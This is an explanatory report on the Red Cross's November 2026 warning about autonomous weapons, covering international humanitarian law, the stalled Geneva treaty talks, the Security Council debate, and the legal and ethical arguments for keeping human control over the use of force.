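# The Red Cross's November 2026 warning that AI weapons may soon escape human control

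## The Red Cross, autonomous weapons and the laws of war

An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. States agreed rules for a crude version, sea mines that explode on contact, in 1907. Newer versions carry sensors and software, sometimes including artificial intelligence (AI), and a group of government experts has met in Geneva since 2017 to discuss what to do about them. In November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian body, warned governments that they were running out of time to set limits. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, took the warning to the UN Security Council on November 24.

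The warning concerns human control over the use of force, not machines rebelling against their makers. Control here means that people understand and can influence a strike well enough to judge it and limit its effects. Many diplomatic texts call this "meaningful human control".

### The ICRC and its mandate

The ICRC was founded in 1863. States adopted the first Geneva Convention a year later on its initiative, and the ICRC has urged governments ever since to adapt international humanitarian law (IHL), or the laws of war, to new means of fighting. IHL limits whom and what armed forces may attack, and how.

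The ICRC is legally an association under the Swiss Civil Code, but states gave it its mandate to protect and assist the victims of war through the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocols and the statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement. The 1949 conventions bind every state, according to the ICRC's *Our mandate and mission*, and more than three-quarters of states have also joined the first two protocols. This treaty basis distinguishes the ICRC from UN agencies and non-governmental organisations. It is also separate from the 191 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, which belong to the same movement. The ICRC takes no side in a conflict and often deals with the warring parties in confidence. Its money comes mainly from voluntary donations by governments and national societies, according to the ICRC, so many of the governments it lobbies also fund its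 work.

Spoljaric (2023) told a conference in Luxembourg that the ICRC did not call for new treaties "often, or lightly". This reluctance fits its view of existing law. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an ICRC legal position paper, treats the principles of IHL as technology neutral, so they govern a new weapon whether or not any treaty mentions it. Asking for a new treaty carries some risk, because a government that dislikes limits can argue that if new rules are needed to stop a weapon, the old ones must permit it. The ICRC's position largely answers this argument, since it holds that existing law already prohibits some autonomous weapons outright.

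Spoljaric's main reason for seeking a new agreement was that states disagree about which limits follow from the existing rules. A new agreement would settle some of those disagreements, strengthen legal protection and address ethical concerns that the law does not fully cover. The ICRC wants states to ban the least predictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people, and to restrict the rest.

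### How an autonomous weapon works

A person first activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals around it. The system compares those measurements with a target profile, the set of sensor readings that it treats as a target. A profile might combine the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle with its speed and direction of travel. When the readings match, the weapon applies force without anyone having to confirm the match.

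The user therefore chooses a kind of target, an area and a period, but not the specific target or the exact place and time of the strike. Neil Davison, a scientific and policy adviser at the ICRC, says it is "the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user" (Davison, in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*). The anti-personnel landmine is the simplest case. A soldier lays it and leaves, and whoever steps on it next sets it off.

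How much this matters depends on how well the profile separates targets from everything else. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that reacts to the sonar signature, shape and course of an enemy submarine with one that reacts to the utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to set off the submarine weapon, but the truck weapon might well strike a family fleeing in the same model of truck.

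Armed forces already use weapons that fit the definition. Warships carry close-in weapon systems, which detect incoming missiles and engage them at short range with guns or missiles, and some armoured vehicles have active protection systems that work similarly against projectiles. Mines aside, the ICRC describes present practice as fairly restrained. Most such weapons operate where there are no civilians, many stay fixed in one place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. The ICRC is concerned that armed forces will loosen these conditions.

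Several states share the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons, but others are in use, and the support unit of the Geneva talks compiled a list of definitions in 2023. Under a definition broad enough to include landmines, autonomous weapons have existed for generations. The type of target, the place and the degree of supervision are therefore much more useful for judging whether people are losing control than the fact that armies use such weapons.

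### Drones, loitering munitions and decision-support software

Most armed drones are not autonomous weapons. The operator of a remotely piloted drone may be far from the battlefield but still identifies the target and decides to fire. A common example is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, often a small quadcopter carrying an explosive, which a pilot crashes into a target using video from its front-facing camera. The pilot chooses what the drone hits but can easily make a mistake. The ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* on drones warn that low-resolution cameras often make it hard to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

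A drone can use a lot of AI and still not be an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, which depends on only two functions, selecting the target and applying force to it. A drone that navigates by itself, or that locks on to a target somebody has already picked, falls outside the definition.

A loitering munition is an armed drone that waits over an area and then dives onto a target, destroying itself in the strike. Some models attack military radars, tanks or armoured vehicles autonomously. Spoljaric said in 2023 that, as she understood it, operators still guided most loitering weapons to targets they had chosen, but some militaries and manufacturers intended to let them strike on their own. For many remote-controlled weapons, she said, the change might require only a software update or a new doctrine. Loitering munitions are therefore hard to police, because two that look the same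 may operate under different degrees of human control.

An AI decision-support system is software that helps people plan attacks, for instance by proposing or ranking targets, but leaves the decision to strike with them. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in its *Frequently asked questions*, gives target-recommendation systems in Gaza and Ukraine as current examples. Such software is not itself a weapon, and the ICRC's legal paper on autonomous weapons does not cover it. The ICRC is still concerned about it, mainly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. An officer short of time may approve one recommendation after another without really examining any of them, so that a human formally makes each decision but may exercise little judgement. The ICRC also thinks that such software, used carefully, could gather information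 about where civilians are or suggest a means of attack that would harm fewer of them.

### What AI changes

A weapon can be autonomous without AI. A pressure mine contains none, and air-defence systems generally follow simple rules that programmers wrote in advance. AI changes how a weapon recognises a target and how well people can predict what it will do.

In a rule-based system, an engineer specifies which readings count as a match. In machine learning, the form of AI at issue here, developers train software on data and the software builds its own model of the task. Davison says "the software writes itself in a way". Developers can test such a model but often cannot explain why it produced a particular output, which engineers call the "black box" problem. Some systems also keep learning during use, so a weapon might later target something it would not have targeted during testing.

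Simple weapons are also unpredictable, because the circumstances of their use are uncertain. Engineers fully understand how a landmine works, but nobody can say who will step on it. Machine learning adds uncertainty about how the weapon itself works. Swarms, in which many drones coordinate with one another, can add more, because the group may behave in ways that nobody programmed into any single drone. The ICRC doubts that a commander could anticipate the effects of such a system when the best available forecast is a set of probabilities. Opponents also have every reason to make the software fail by tampering with its data or deceiving its sensors.

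### The rules on attacks and new weapons

Three rules of IHL matter most for these weapons. The ICRC considers all three customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined.

**Distinction** means that armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender or when wounds or sickness leave them defenceless, and that can happen within seconds. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or capturing it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank is a military objective by its nature, while a hotel can become one when troops are staying there and may stop being one when they leave. The rule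 also forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as those not directed at a specific military objective, and weapons that cannot be aimed at one.

**Proportionality** applies even when the target is lawful. Commanders must not launch an attack if they can expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They judge this beforehand, based on what they can reasonably foresee, and must include indirect harm, such as the effects on a city of damage to its critical infrastructure. The military advantage of destroying a target changes during a battle, so destroying the same type of vehicle may bring a much greater advantage on one day than on another.

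**Precautions in attack** are the practical steps that go with the other two rules. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and give civilians an effective warning unless circumstances prevent it. "Feasible" means practicable at the time, considering both humanitarian and military factors. If they learn that the target is unlawful or that the harm to civilians would be excessive, they must do what they can to cancel or suspend the attack. This duty continues after the order is given, and it is hard to see how anyone could fulfil it without a way to monitor and stop the weapon.

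Lawyers disagree about whether an "attack" by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it or only when something triggers the strike. The ICRC says it begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a person can make the assessments the rules require. On this reading, a commander must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out would comply with those rules, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active.

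A fourth obligation is to review new weapons before they are used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review, and its reviewers need to know how the weapon will behave in normal use, which is difficult if the software is opaque. They must repeat the review after any modification that alters the weapon's function or effects. The ICRC reasons that if a system keeps learning, changes in how it selects or engages targets would require a new review. It considers these reviews essential but no substitute for limits that states agree on together.

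### The treaty behind the Geneva talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or affect civilians indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, and the actual prohibitions are in protocols attached to it. States choose which protocols to join, with a minimum of two, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. The five existing protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left over from war. By July 2023 the convention had 126 parties but the last of these protocols had only 97, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Any party may propose a further protocol, which, unlike a political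 declaration, would legally bind the states that joined it. The parties take decisions by consensus. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, by two UNODA officials (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), explains that consensus means the absence of a formal objection and so differs from unanimity, since a state can let a text pass while disliking parts of it. A single objection can still block a decision, which is why critics speak of a veto. But the relevant article of the rules of procedure names no voting method, and the UN's own lawyers advised in 1995 that the conference was free to choose a different procedure, according to *Majorities, Not Consensus*, from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg.

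## What the Red Cross said in November 2026

The parties to the CCW opened their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva on November 16, 2026, and could have used it to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons. The ICRC built its campaign around the conference, issuing statements shortly before, during and after it. The statements all followed from an appeal the ICRC had first made with the UN three years earlier.

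### The joint appeals of 2023 and 2026

On October 5, 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Spoljaric called on world leaders to negotiate a legally binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others, and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026", according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). They argued that clear red lines "will benefit all States", presumably addressing governments that think any limit would put them at a disadvantage to their rivals.

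The 2026 date seems to have been a diplomatic target rather than a forecast of what the technology could do by then. States missed it by a wide margin. The ICRC had wanted them to finish negotiations in 2026, but in June of that year it was still looking for a way to get negotiations started. Its advocacy paper, *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026), proposed launching them at the November conference.

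Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on August 25, which UN spokesperson Alessandra Vellucci read out in Geneva. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines targeting humans autonomously, as ABC News reported in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The red line concerns weapons aimed at people, not, for example, systems that shoot down missiles. "Close to" also implies that they thought nobody had clearly crossed it yet. They said their fundamental concerns had not changed since 2023, but the risks had grown.

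Guterres and Spoljaric said that scientists and engineers working on these systems had "themselves raised the alarm" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and thought governments could hardly stay passive when the designers were asking for limits. This is evidence that some well-informed people are worried, but it does not establish how any particular weapon performs. Guterres and Spoljaric called the Geneva conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules.

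Laurent Gisel, who spoke for the ICRC about the August appeal, stressed that the organisation was not asking for a ban on every autonomous weapon, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. He said bans were essential for two categories he called "the most unacceptable", presumably the unpredictable weapons and those aimed at people.

### Statements around the Geneva conference

On November 12, four days before the conference opened, the ICRC (2026) published a statement in which Spoljaric urged states to make sure that the future of warfare "is not handed over to machines". The wording "handed over" implies that control would be lost through decisions that governments and armed forces make, rather than seized by machines.

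Guterres addressed the opening session by video. Delegates from more than 120 states were attending, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026). He urged them to move towards negotiating a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" and to prevent "the use and spread of these merciless weapons".

The ICRC issued its own statement on November 18, the third day of the conference. It said in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states had to act now to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". The word "preserve" implies that people still have this control, which fits the ICRC's view that present practice is still fairly restrained.

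Delegates at the conference agreed to continue their discussions for another two years. In a statement published on November 20 and updated the next day, the ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", which is a formal instruction to draft a treaty. It repeated its call for binding rules.

### "Impossible to control"

Two days after the conference ended, the Pakistani newspaper The News International ran a story headlined *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* (2026). It drew on a Guardian report, including remarks by Cordula Droege, an ICRC official. Droege was more careful than the headline, saying, "If we leave this unregulated, it will be much more difficult to put the ..."

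Droege warned that if governments failed to regulate AI weapons, they would find it difficult to impose rules once the weapons had spread. She did not say it would be impossible. She was describing governments' control over the weapons, though the headline could suggest weapons that ignore their operators. She added that the ICRC wanted "red lines that should never be crossed", not a ban on all autonomous weapons.

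ICRC officials use "control" in two easily confused senses. Usually they mean human control over the use of force. In its position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2021) traced the loss of this control to "difficulties in anticipating and limiting their effects". A weapon can work as its designers intended and still escape control in this sense, as a landmine does.

At other times they mean governments' control over who has the weapons and how armed forces may use them. Guterres and Spoljaric used the word this way in August, when they imagined future generations asking whether leaders had acted before the weapons "proliferated beyond control". This is probably the closest the ICRC's leadership came to the newspaper headline.

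Either kind of control can fail without the other. Piloted FPV drones could spread to every armed group in the world, a serious failure of arms control, while a person still chose the target of each strike. One well-regulated army could also own a small number of weapons whose effects its commanders could not foresee. The ICRC connects the two problems. It expects weapons that weaken human control over force to become common if governments do not agree on limits soon, which would make those weapons harder to limit.

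### Spoljaric's speech to the Security Council

Spoljaric spoke to the Security Council on November 24, four days after the conference ended, in a high-level open debate titled "Conflict Resolution in an Era of Rapid Technological Change". The Council has 15 members, five of them permanent and able to veto its resolutions, but other states and invited speakers can also speak in an open debate. The audience was different from the one in Geneva, where diplomats were arguing over a mandate for one treaty.

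The principle she proposed was also broader than that treaty. The ICRC (2026) published the speech under a title that refers to any "weapon, technology or method of war". A method of war is a way of fighting, such as a siege, and the phrase is broad enough to include an army's use of software to choose targets.

In *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons*, a report for the Syrian state news agency SANA, Deeb (2026) summarised Spoljaric's argument. She warned that the world was approaching a point at which machines' decisions could increasingly determine whether people live or die. She said that technology does not limit its own use in war, so governments had to set and enforce the limits. They had to act immediately, because delay could allow the capabilities to become widespread and increasingly difficult to control. Deeb paraphrased the speech, so the wording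 may be stronger or weaker than Spoljaric's own.

The ICRC had already made the middle step, that technology sets no limits on itself, in a blog post of October 15, *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026). The point is a response to people who hope that better engineering will solve the problem. More accurate sensors might reduce some errors, but an engineer cannot decide for an army how large an area a weapon may search, how long it may stay active or whether it may attack people. The ICRC wants states to make those choices together and in advance.

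Her central demand was that humans remain responsible for decisions in armed conflict. The ICRC needs "responsible" to mean both that a person actually makes the decision, with enough information to judge it, and that the same person answers for the result.

With decision-support systems, an officer may answer for a strike without really having examined it. Spoljaric cautioned that AI-powered systems of this kind could generate targeting decisions on a large scale that violate IHL. She did not accuse a particular army. As a hypothetical example, if software wrongly identifies a building as a military objective in one of every fifty recommendations, an army that acts on a thousand recommendations will strike about twenty wrong buildings unless its reviewers catch the mistakes. An analyst with the same error rate would do far less damage because one person cannot examine a thousand buildings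 in the same time. An honest mistake does not necessarily break the law, but reviewers who approve recommendations faster than they can check them may well fall short of the duty to verify targets.

The ICRC also warned about decision-support systems, but the treaty it seeks as its main remedy would regulate autonomous weapons, not software that only recommends targets. An army could obey such a treaty completely and still use the software carelessly.

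The ICRC has made less definite proposals for this wider use of AI than for autonomous weapons. In an earlier statement on AI in warfare, it asked states to conclude a binding instrument on autonomous weapons as soon as possible, and urged them to take a "human-centered approach to military AI" more generally. Under that approach, states would assess realistically whether a system was likely to comply with IHL and would keep human judgement in every decision that put people's lives or dignity at risk. The ICRC also wanted structured discussions of military AI in both the Security Council and the General Assembly.

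Spoljaric also said that technology companies share with governments a responsibility to help make battlefields safer for civilians. A CCW protocol would not bind companies directly, since only states can join it. Governments would have to impose any duties on companies through national law or through contracts for buying weapons and software.

### The debate around the speech

In November, Latvia held the UN Security Council's monthly presidency for the first time, with new technologies and Ukraine among its priorities, according to the Latvian Foreign Ministry's *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council* (2026). Latvia's president chaired the debate.

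Besides weapons, the Council was considering how new tools could strengthen early warning, mediation and peacekeeping, according to a UN News preview carried by allAfrica as *Security Council Live* (2026). In 2021 the Council had recognised technology as a potential "force multiplier" for UN peacekeepers, and a July 2026 review of UN peace operations had made closing the technology gap a priority. Spoljaric was therefore speaking to governments that wanted to use more of this technology as well as governments that feared it.

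Guterres spoke to both groups. According to Deeb, he said responsible use of AI could help mediators reach more of society but could not replace the trust between people on which peace depends. He then named three risks: the use of AI on the battlefield, the spread of falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry.

His remarks about warfare were similar to Spoljaric's. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that wars had become "proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting" and that algorithms were reportedly shaping more life-and-death decisions. He said these capabilities were within reach of armed groups as well as states. He also said that humans had to keep control of decisions to kill, and that nobody should be able to use AI as "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability".

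Guterres went further than the ICRC's campaign. He called the possible integration of AI with nuclear command, control and communication systems a recipe for catastrophe, and said that only human beings should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He wanted companies to answer for the AI systems they build, as aircraft and medicine manufacturers do for their products. For the most advanced AI systems, he asked governments to agree on common baselines and ways to evaluate risks, with independent oversight. He said the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carried the greatest responsibility.

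He also repeated his call for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument for lethal autonomous weapons. "Killer robots must have no place in our future," he told the Council, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Taken literally, his statement would rule out more than the ICRC wants to ban. The difference is probably more rhetoric than policy, since Guterres had asked the Geneva conference a week earlier for both prohibitions and restrictions. Still, the wording makes the joint position easier to misunderstand, and a government that relies on autonomous air defences might reasonably ask which version it would have to sign.

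India's representative, Harish Parvathaneni, called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict, the Deccan Chronicle reported in *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). He also said that AI-enabled analysis, satellite imagery and digital platforms could help the UN anticipate crises and respond more effectively. A government can support human oversight without committing to a new treaty, since it could provide that oversight through its own military rules. "Oversight" can also describe anything from approving each strike to watching a screen and being able to intervene.

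The Council also has a new informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on November 18, the day the ICRC issued its statement in Geneva. This goes some way towards the structured discussions the ICRC had requested. However, a group that exchanges views cannot replace a body with a mandate to draft a treaty, which around 100 countries had just failed to obtain in Geneva.

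### Four claims in the warning

The statements combine four claims, and a person could consistently accept some of them and reject others.

**Weapons are moving towards less human control.** Guterres and Spoljaric said in August that "a race towards greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well under way". Evidence for this has to come from what armed forces deploy and how they use it. Cases where a machine now does a step that a person used to do, such as confirming a target, would be better evidence than growing drone numbers or manufacturers' claims. Pilots control most drones, and manufacturers have an obvious reason to exaggerate what their products can do alone.

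**Law and ethics require human control.** The core of this claim, which is in the title of Spoljaric's speech, is that nothing should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control". This is partly a moral judgement, so facts alone cannot prove or disprove it, but some of the reasons behind it are factual. The ICRC believes that commanders cannot make the assessments IHL requires if they cannot foresee a weapon's effects, and that human judgement protects civilians. If tests showed that machines distinguished soldiers from civilians better than people do, or that human supervisors rarely corrected a machine's mistakes, the ICRC would have to rely more on the moral argument.

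**Existing rules do not secure that control.** In August, Guterres and Spoljaric described a widening "gap between technological capability and regulatory constraint", as Common Dreams reported. The ICRC holds that IHL already applies to these weapons, so the gap must lie in what states think the general rules require of a particular weapon, and in whether anyone can hold states to those requirements. A government may agree that humans must stay in control but argue that IHL and its own weapon reviews are enough to ensure it.

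**Limits will be much harder to set later.** Guterres and Spoljaric said in August that there was "still a chance to set limits", and Droege made the same point in the remark about the genie. They argue that as a weapon spreads and more armed forces come to depend on it, fewer of them will agree to give it up. UN News listed as a key fact for the Security Council debate that AI and other new technologies now spread around the world within months rather than decades. That figure may not hold for weapons, which also need airframes, sensors, explosives and trained crews. But Spoljaric had earlier observed that some remote-controlled weapons may need only a software update to strike on their own, which suggests that forces that already have the hardware could make the change quickly. The missed 2026 deadline shows that diplomacy is slow, but not that a later agreement would be harder to reach.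 States have sometimes banned weapons after using them for decades, as many did with anti-personnel mines in 1997.

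## The legal and ethical case for human control

The claims that law and ethics require human control, and that existing rules ensure it, depend largely on argument, and battlefield evidence cannot settle them. The ICRC set out its reasoning most fully in 2021, and its opponents dispute several steps.

### The ICRC's 2021 position

The ICRC first publicly raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011 and began urging states to agree on limits in 2015. It left open for years whether those limits should be binding law, policy standards or shared practice. In May 2021 the ICRC (2021) recommended new binding rules, consisting of two prohibitions and a set of restrictions.

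The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It thinks such weapons are already unlawful because customary law forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so a treaty would mainly clarify which weapons that rule covers. The prohibition would apply to a weapon's use as well as its design. It could cover a weapon with opaque software, but also a simple, well-understood weapon that an army released over a crowded city for a week.

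The other prohibition would cover autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC bases this one on ethics as well as law. It finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, though it does not claim that every such weapon would break the law. In 2021 it knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except landmines, which many states had already banned. It could therefore present the prohibition as consistent with existing practice.

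For all other autonomous weapons the ICRC proposes restrictions, which it drew mostly from what armed forces already did.

| What states would restrict | Example of a limit | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Only objects that are military by nature, such as radars or warships | An ordinary vehicle or building stops being a lawful target after the weapon's launch |
| Duration and area | A short active period over a small zone | Circumstances change before the weapon strikes |
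| Scale | A maximum number of strikes | Each further strike is another chance for the user's assessment to be out of date |
| Situation of use | Open sea far from shipping lanes, or a fenced military compound | Civilians trigger the weapon or are close to its target |
| Supervision | An operator who can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time | Nobody notices that the attack should stop |

The ICRC was still calling for both prohibitions in August 2026. That year it added mostly legal detail, about repeat reviews for systems that keep learning and about when an attack begins. It chose activation as the start of an attack, which matters because a commander could otherwise postpone the legal assessment until the sensors found a match, when no person would be making one.

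### The legal argument, step by step

The argument starts from the premise that international humanitarian law binds people. A weapon cannot obey or break the law, so whoever uses it has to follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Those rules require judgements about each attack, such as who is using a truck and who is standing near it, and the answers can change within minutes.

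The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC concludes that the user may be unable to make the judgements the law requires.

The word "may" matters because a stronger conclusion would rule out the missile defences on warships. A naval officer who switches on such a system does not know which missile will trigger it, but knows that almost anything approaching the ship at a missile's speed is a weapon. The officer can make the legal assessment in advance because so little can change. The ICRC therefore argues that an assessment made at activation becomes less reliable the longer the weapon is active, the wider the area it covers, and the more varied the things that might match its target profile.

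One objection is that soldiers have never known exactly what they would hit. A gunner firing over a hill cannot see who is behind it. Under IHL, soldiers are expected to make a reasonable judgement based on the available information, not to be certain. But someone chose where and when the gunner would fire, so a report that civilians had just arrived there would bear directly on that decision.

A closer comparison is a commander who orders a patrol to attack any enemy vehicles it meets. This commander also gives up the choice of target, time and place, but the patrol's members have their own duties under IHL and can reassess the situation when they meet a vehicle. If the commander sends an autonomous weapon instead, nobody takes over those duties.

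The ICRC thinks software is unlikely to be able to make an equivalent judgement where people are the targets. Civilians take part in fighting, and soldiers surrender or react to wounds, in so many different ways that it doubts a standard target profile could capture the legal categories. Machine learning weakens this argument somewhat, because software can learn from thousands of examples of surrender without developers having to define it. But more flexible software usually behaves in ways that are harder to explain, which brings the weapon closer to the ICRC's prohibition on unpredictable systems.

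A critic might reply that nobody can explain a soldier's brain either, and that thorough testing could show a system to be reliable even if nobody understands how it works. This reply is serious, but its main weakness is that test results hold only for conditions similar to the test, and an enemy will try hard to create different ones.

### An attack near a town

Suppose a commander learns that an enemy armoured column is moving along a road near a town. The commander launches several loitering munitions that will search ten kilometres of the road for two hours and strike anything with the heat signature, size and shape of an armoured vehicle. The latest reports show no civilians on the road. Armoured vehicles are military by nature, and at launch the commander has good reason to think the attack is lawful.

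After forty minutes, the crew of one vehicle stop, open the hatches and hold up a white cloth. IHL forbids anyone to attack them once they have clearly surrendered. But their engine is still hot and the hull has not changed shape, so the vehicle still matches the profile. A drone pilot watching a video feed might notice the cloth and break off the attack. The munition can do the same only if its developers built in a way to detect the cloth, and if that works on a cloth of that kind, in that light and from that angle.

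Some armies convert armoured personnel carriers into ambulances and paint a red cross on the sides. International humanitarian law protects these ambulances, but a munition's heat sensor may not register the paint, so the munition could match the vehicle to its target profile and strike it.

A civilian ambulance would not match the target profile, but it might stop beside a damaged armoured vehicle just as another munition dives on that vehicle. The vehicle would be a lawful target, but the expected harm to civilians would be higher than the commander estimated forty minutes earlier, because that estimate did not include a medical crew.

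In each case, IHL would require the people responsible to do everything feasible to cancel the strike if they knew what had happened, but a commander who cannot see the road does not know. Whether the original decision was unlawful depends on what the commander could reasonably have foreseen, and both surrenders and ambulances are fairly easy to foresee near a town.

The ICRC's restrictions would improve this attack without banning the weapon. The commander could cut the search to ten minutes, choose a stretch of road farther from the town, and have an operator watch by video link, with the power to abort. That supervision may fail in the conditions where armies most want autonomy. The ICRC lists the ability to attack under jamming among the benefits that supporters see in these weapons. If jamming cuts the video link, the commander would have to rely on limits set before launch, such as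 a munition that disarms itself when the search time runs out.

### Whether machines could spare more civilians

Some scholars think this kind of example makes human beings look better than they are. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that a machine need not fear for its own survival, so its designers could have it hold fire in doubtful cases where a frightened soldier would shoot. Machines also feel no anger and take no revenge. On this view, the number of deaths is what matters to civilians, and if autonomous weapons eventually killed fewer of them, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

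The US government makes a milder version of the claim. President Trump's June order on military and intelligence uses of AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), lists "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" among the technology's benefits.

The ICRC replies that comparing humans with machines is a mistake, because people use both kinds of weapon. It would instead compare people who attack targets they have chosen with people who use weapons that strike targets they have not specifically chosen. It maintains that the second practice worsens every existing difficulty in foreseeing an attack's effects.

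This is a better way to think about who is responsible, but it does not show which practice would kill fewer civilians. That depends on how often each goes wrong, and the ICRC mostly asserts the answer without demonstrating it. If jamming ruled out piloted drones and an army would otherwise shell the whole road, a well-designed autonomous munition might do less harm.

A stronger reply available to the ICRC is that armies can get much of the humanitarian benefit without autonomy. Software that recognises an ambulance could abort a strike on a target that a person chose. The ambulance would then be hit only if the soldier misjudged the target and the software also failed to recognise it. Autonomy mainly adds speed, numbers and resistance to jamming, which are real military advantages but not reasons to expect fewer civilian deaths.

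### Dignity and killing by sensor match

The ethical argument would still apply if autonomous weapons made no more mistakes than people. The ICRC holds that only humans are moral agents, and that a decision to kill is morally responsible only if a person has really deliberated about it. Without that deliberation, it argues, nobody has recognised the dignity of the person who dies. An autonomous weapon reduces a human life to sensor data, which the ICRC calls "death by algorithm". It also removes the chance that a soldier will choose to spare somebody he could lawfully kill.

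The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has challenged the appeal to dignity by considering the victim's position. A gunner who fires a shell does not recognize the person it kills as an individual, and may never know that the person existed. It is hard to see why death from an autonomous weapon is a greater insult to dignity. Given the choice, many people in a war zone would surely prefer the weapon that was less likely to kill them.

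The objection seriously weakens the broadest form of the argument. Somebody decided to shell that place at that time, but the deliberation may have been brief, and it concerned map coordinates. If such limited deliberation is enough for artillery, the ICRC needs to explain why deliberation at activation is never enough for an autonomous weapon.

The argument is more convincing for weapons that target people. Their target profiles would have to treat certain bodily features, movements or held objects as sufficient reason to kill, and apply that rule to everyone within range. Artillery involves no such rule. Many people find weapons that kill by such a rule repugnant, regardless of the error rate.

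The ICRC's line between targeting people and targeting objects is partly a compromise. A munition that destroys a tank also kills the crew, and a sensor match triggers their deaths just as it would the death of a targeted soldier on foot. The ICRC acknowledges that its concerns extend to all autonomous weapons that endanger people, but says these concerns are most acute when people are the target. It also concedes that those who object to machines making life-and-death decisions do not always specify which weapons they would rule out. Prohibiting only weapons that target people has the practical advantage of not banning missile defences.

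Human restraint is also a mixed argument for human control. Soldiers sometimes show mercy that no rule requires, and sometimes they massacre prisoners against orders. A machine would do neither on its own initiative. But soldiers can also refuse an unlawful order, so a government planning atrocities would have less reason to fear disobedience from autonomous weapons than from conscripts.

### Who answers for a mistake

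Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, gave the accountability argument its best-known form in 2007. He asked who could fairly be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed what would be a war crime. The programmers may have warned that the system could make such mistakes. The commander did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

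The ICRC's argument is narrower. It thinks people remain responsible under IHL whatever weapon they use, but an opaque system can make this responsibility hard to enforce. If nobody can explain why a weapon struck a particular person, investigators will struggle to establish what the user knew or should have known.

Critics answer that there is no gap in responsibility, because a person activated the weapon. In their view, an officer who releases a weapon with unpredictable effects near a town does wrong at that moment, whatever it later hits. US policy takes this approach. The Department of War says its rules require everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

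The critics are right about states, which owe reparation for violations by their armed forces even if no one can identify a guilty individual. Their argument is weaker for criminal trials. International criminal law generally requires intent and knowledge, and the commander in the example neither intended to strike an ambulance nor knew that one was there. A prosecutor might have to show that the launch itself was criminal, which would be difficult if no rule defined how long or how far such a weapon may search.

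Clear limits would make it easier to hold commanders accountable. If a treaty or national law set a maximum duration, a court could find that a commander had broken the rule without reconstructing the software's behaviour. The accountability argument therefore supports precise rules more strongly than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia and the United States maintain that existing international humanitarian law is sufficient. The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School listed both among about ten countries that had consistently resisted a new binding instrument while investing heavily in military AI.

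The position has some merit. IHL already covers every weapon, as the ICRC itself insists, and armed forces have applied words like "feasible" and "excessive" to submarines, bombers and missiles without a new treaty for each. A detailed rule can also become outdated. A limit that made sense for the sensors of 2026 might later forbid a weapon that was safer for civilians than the permitted ones.

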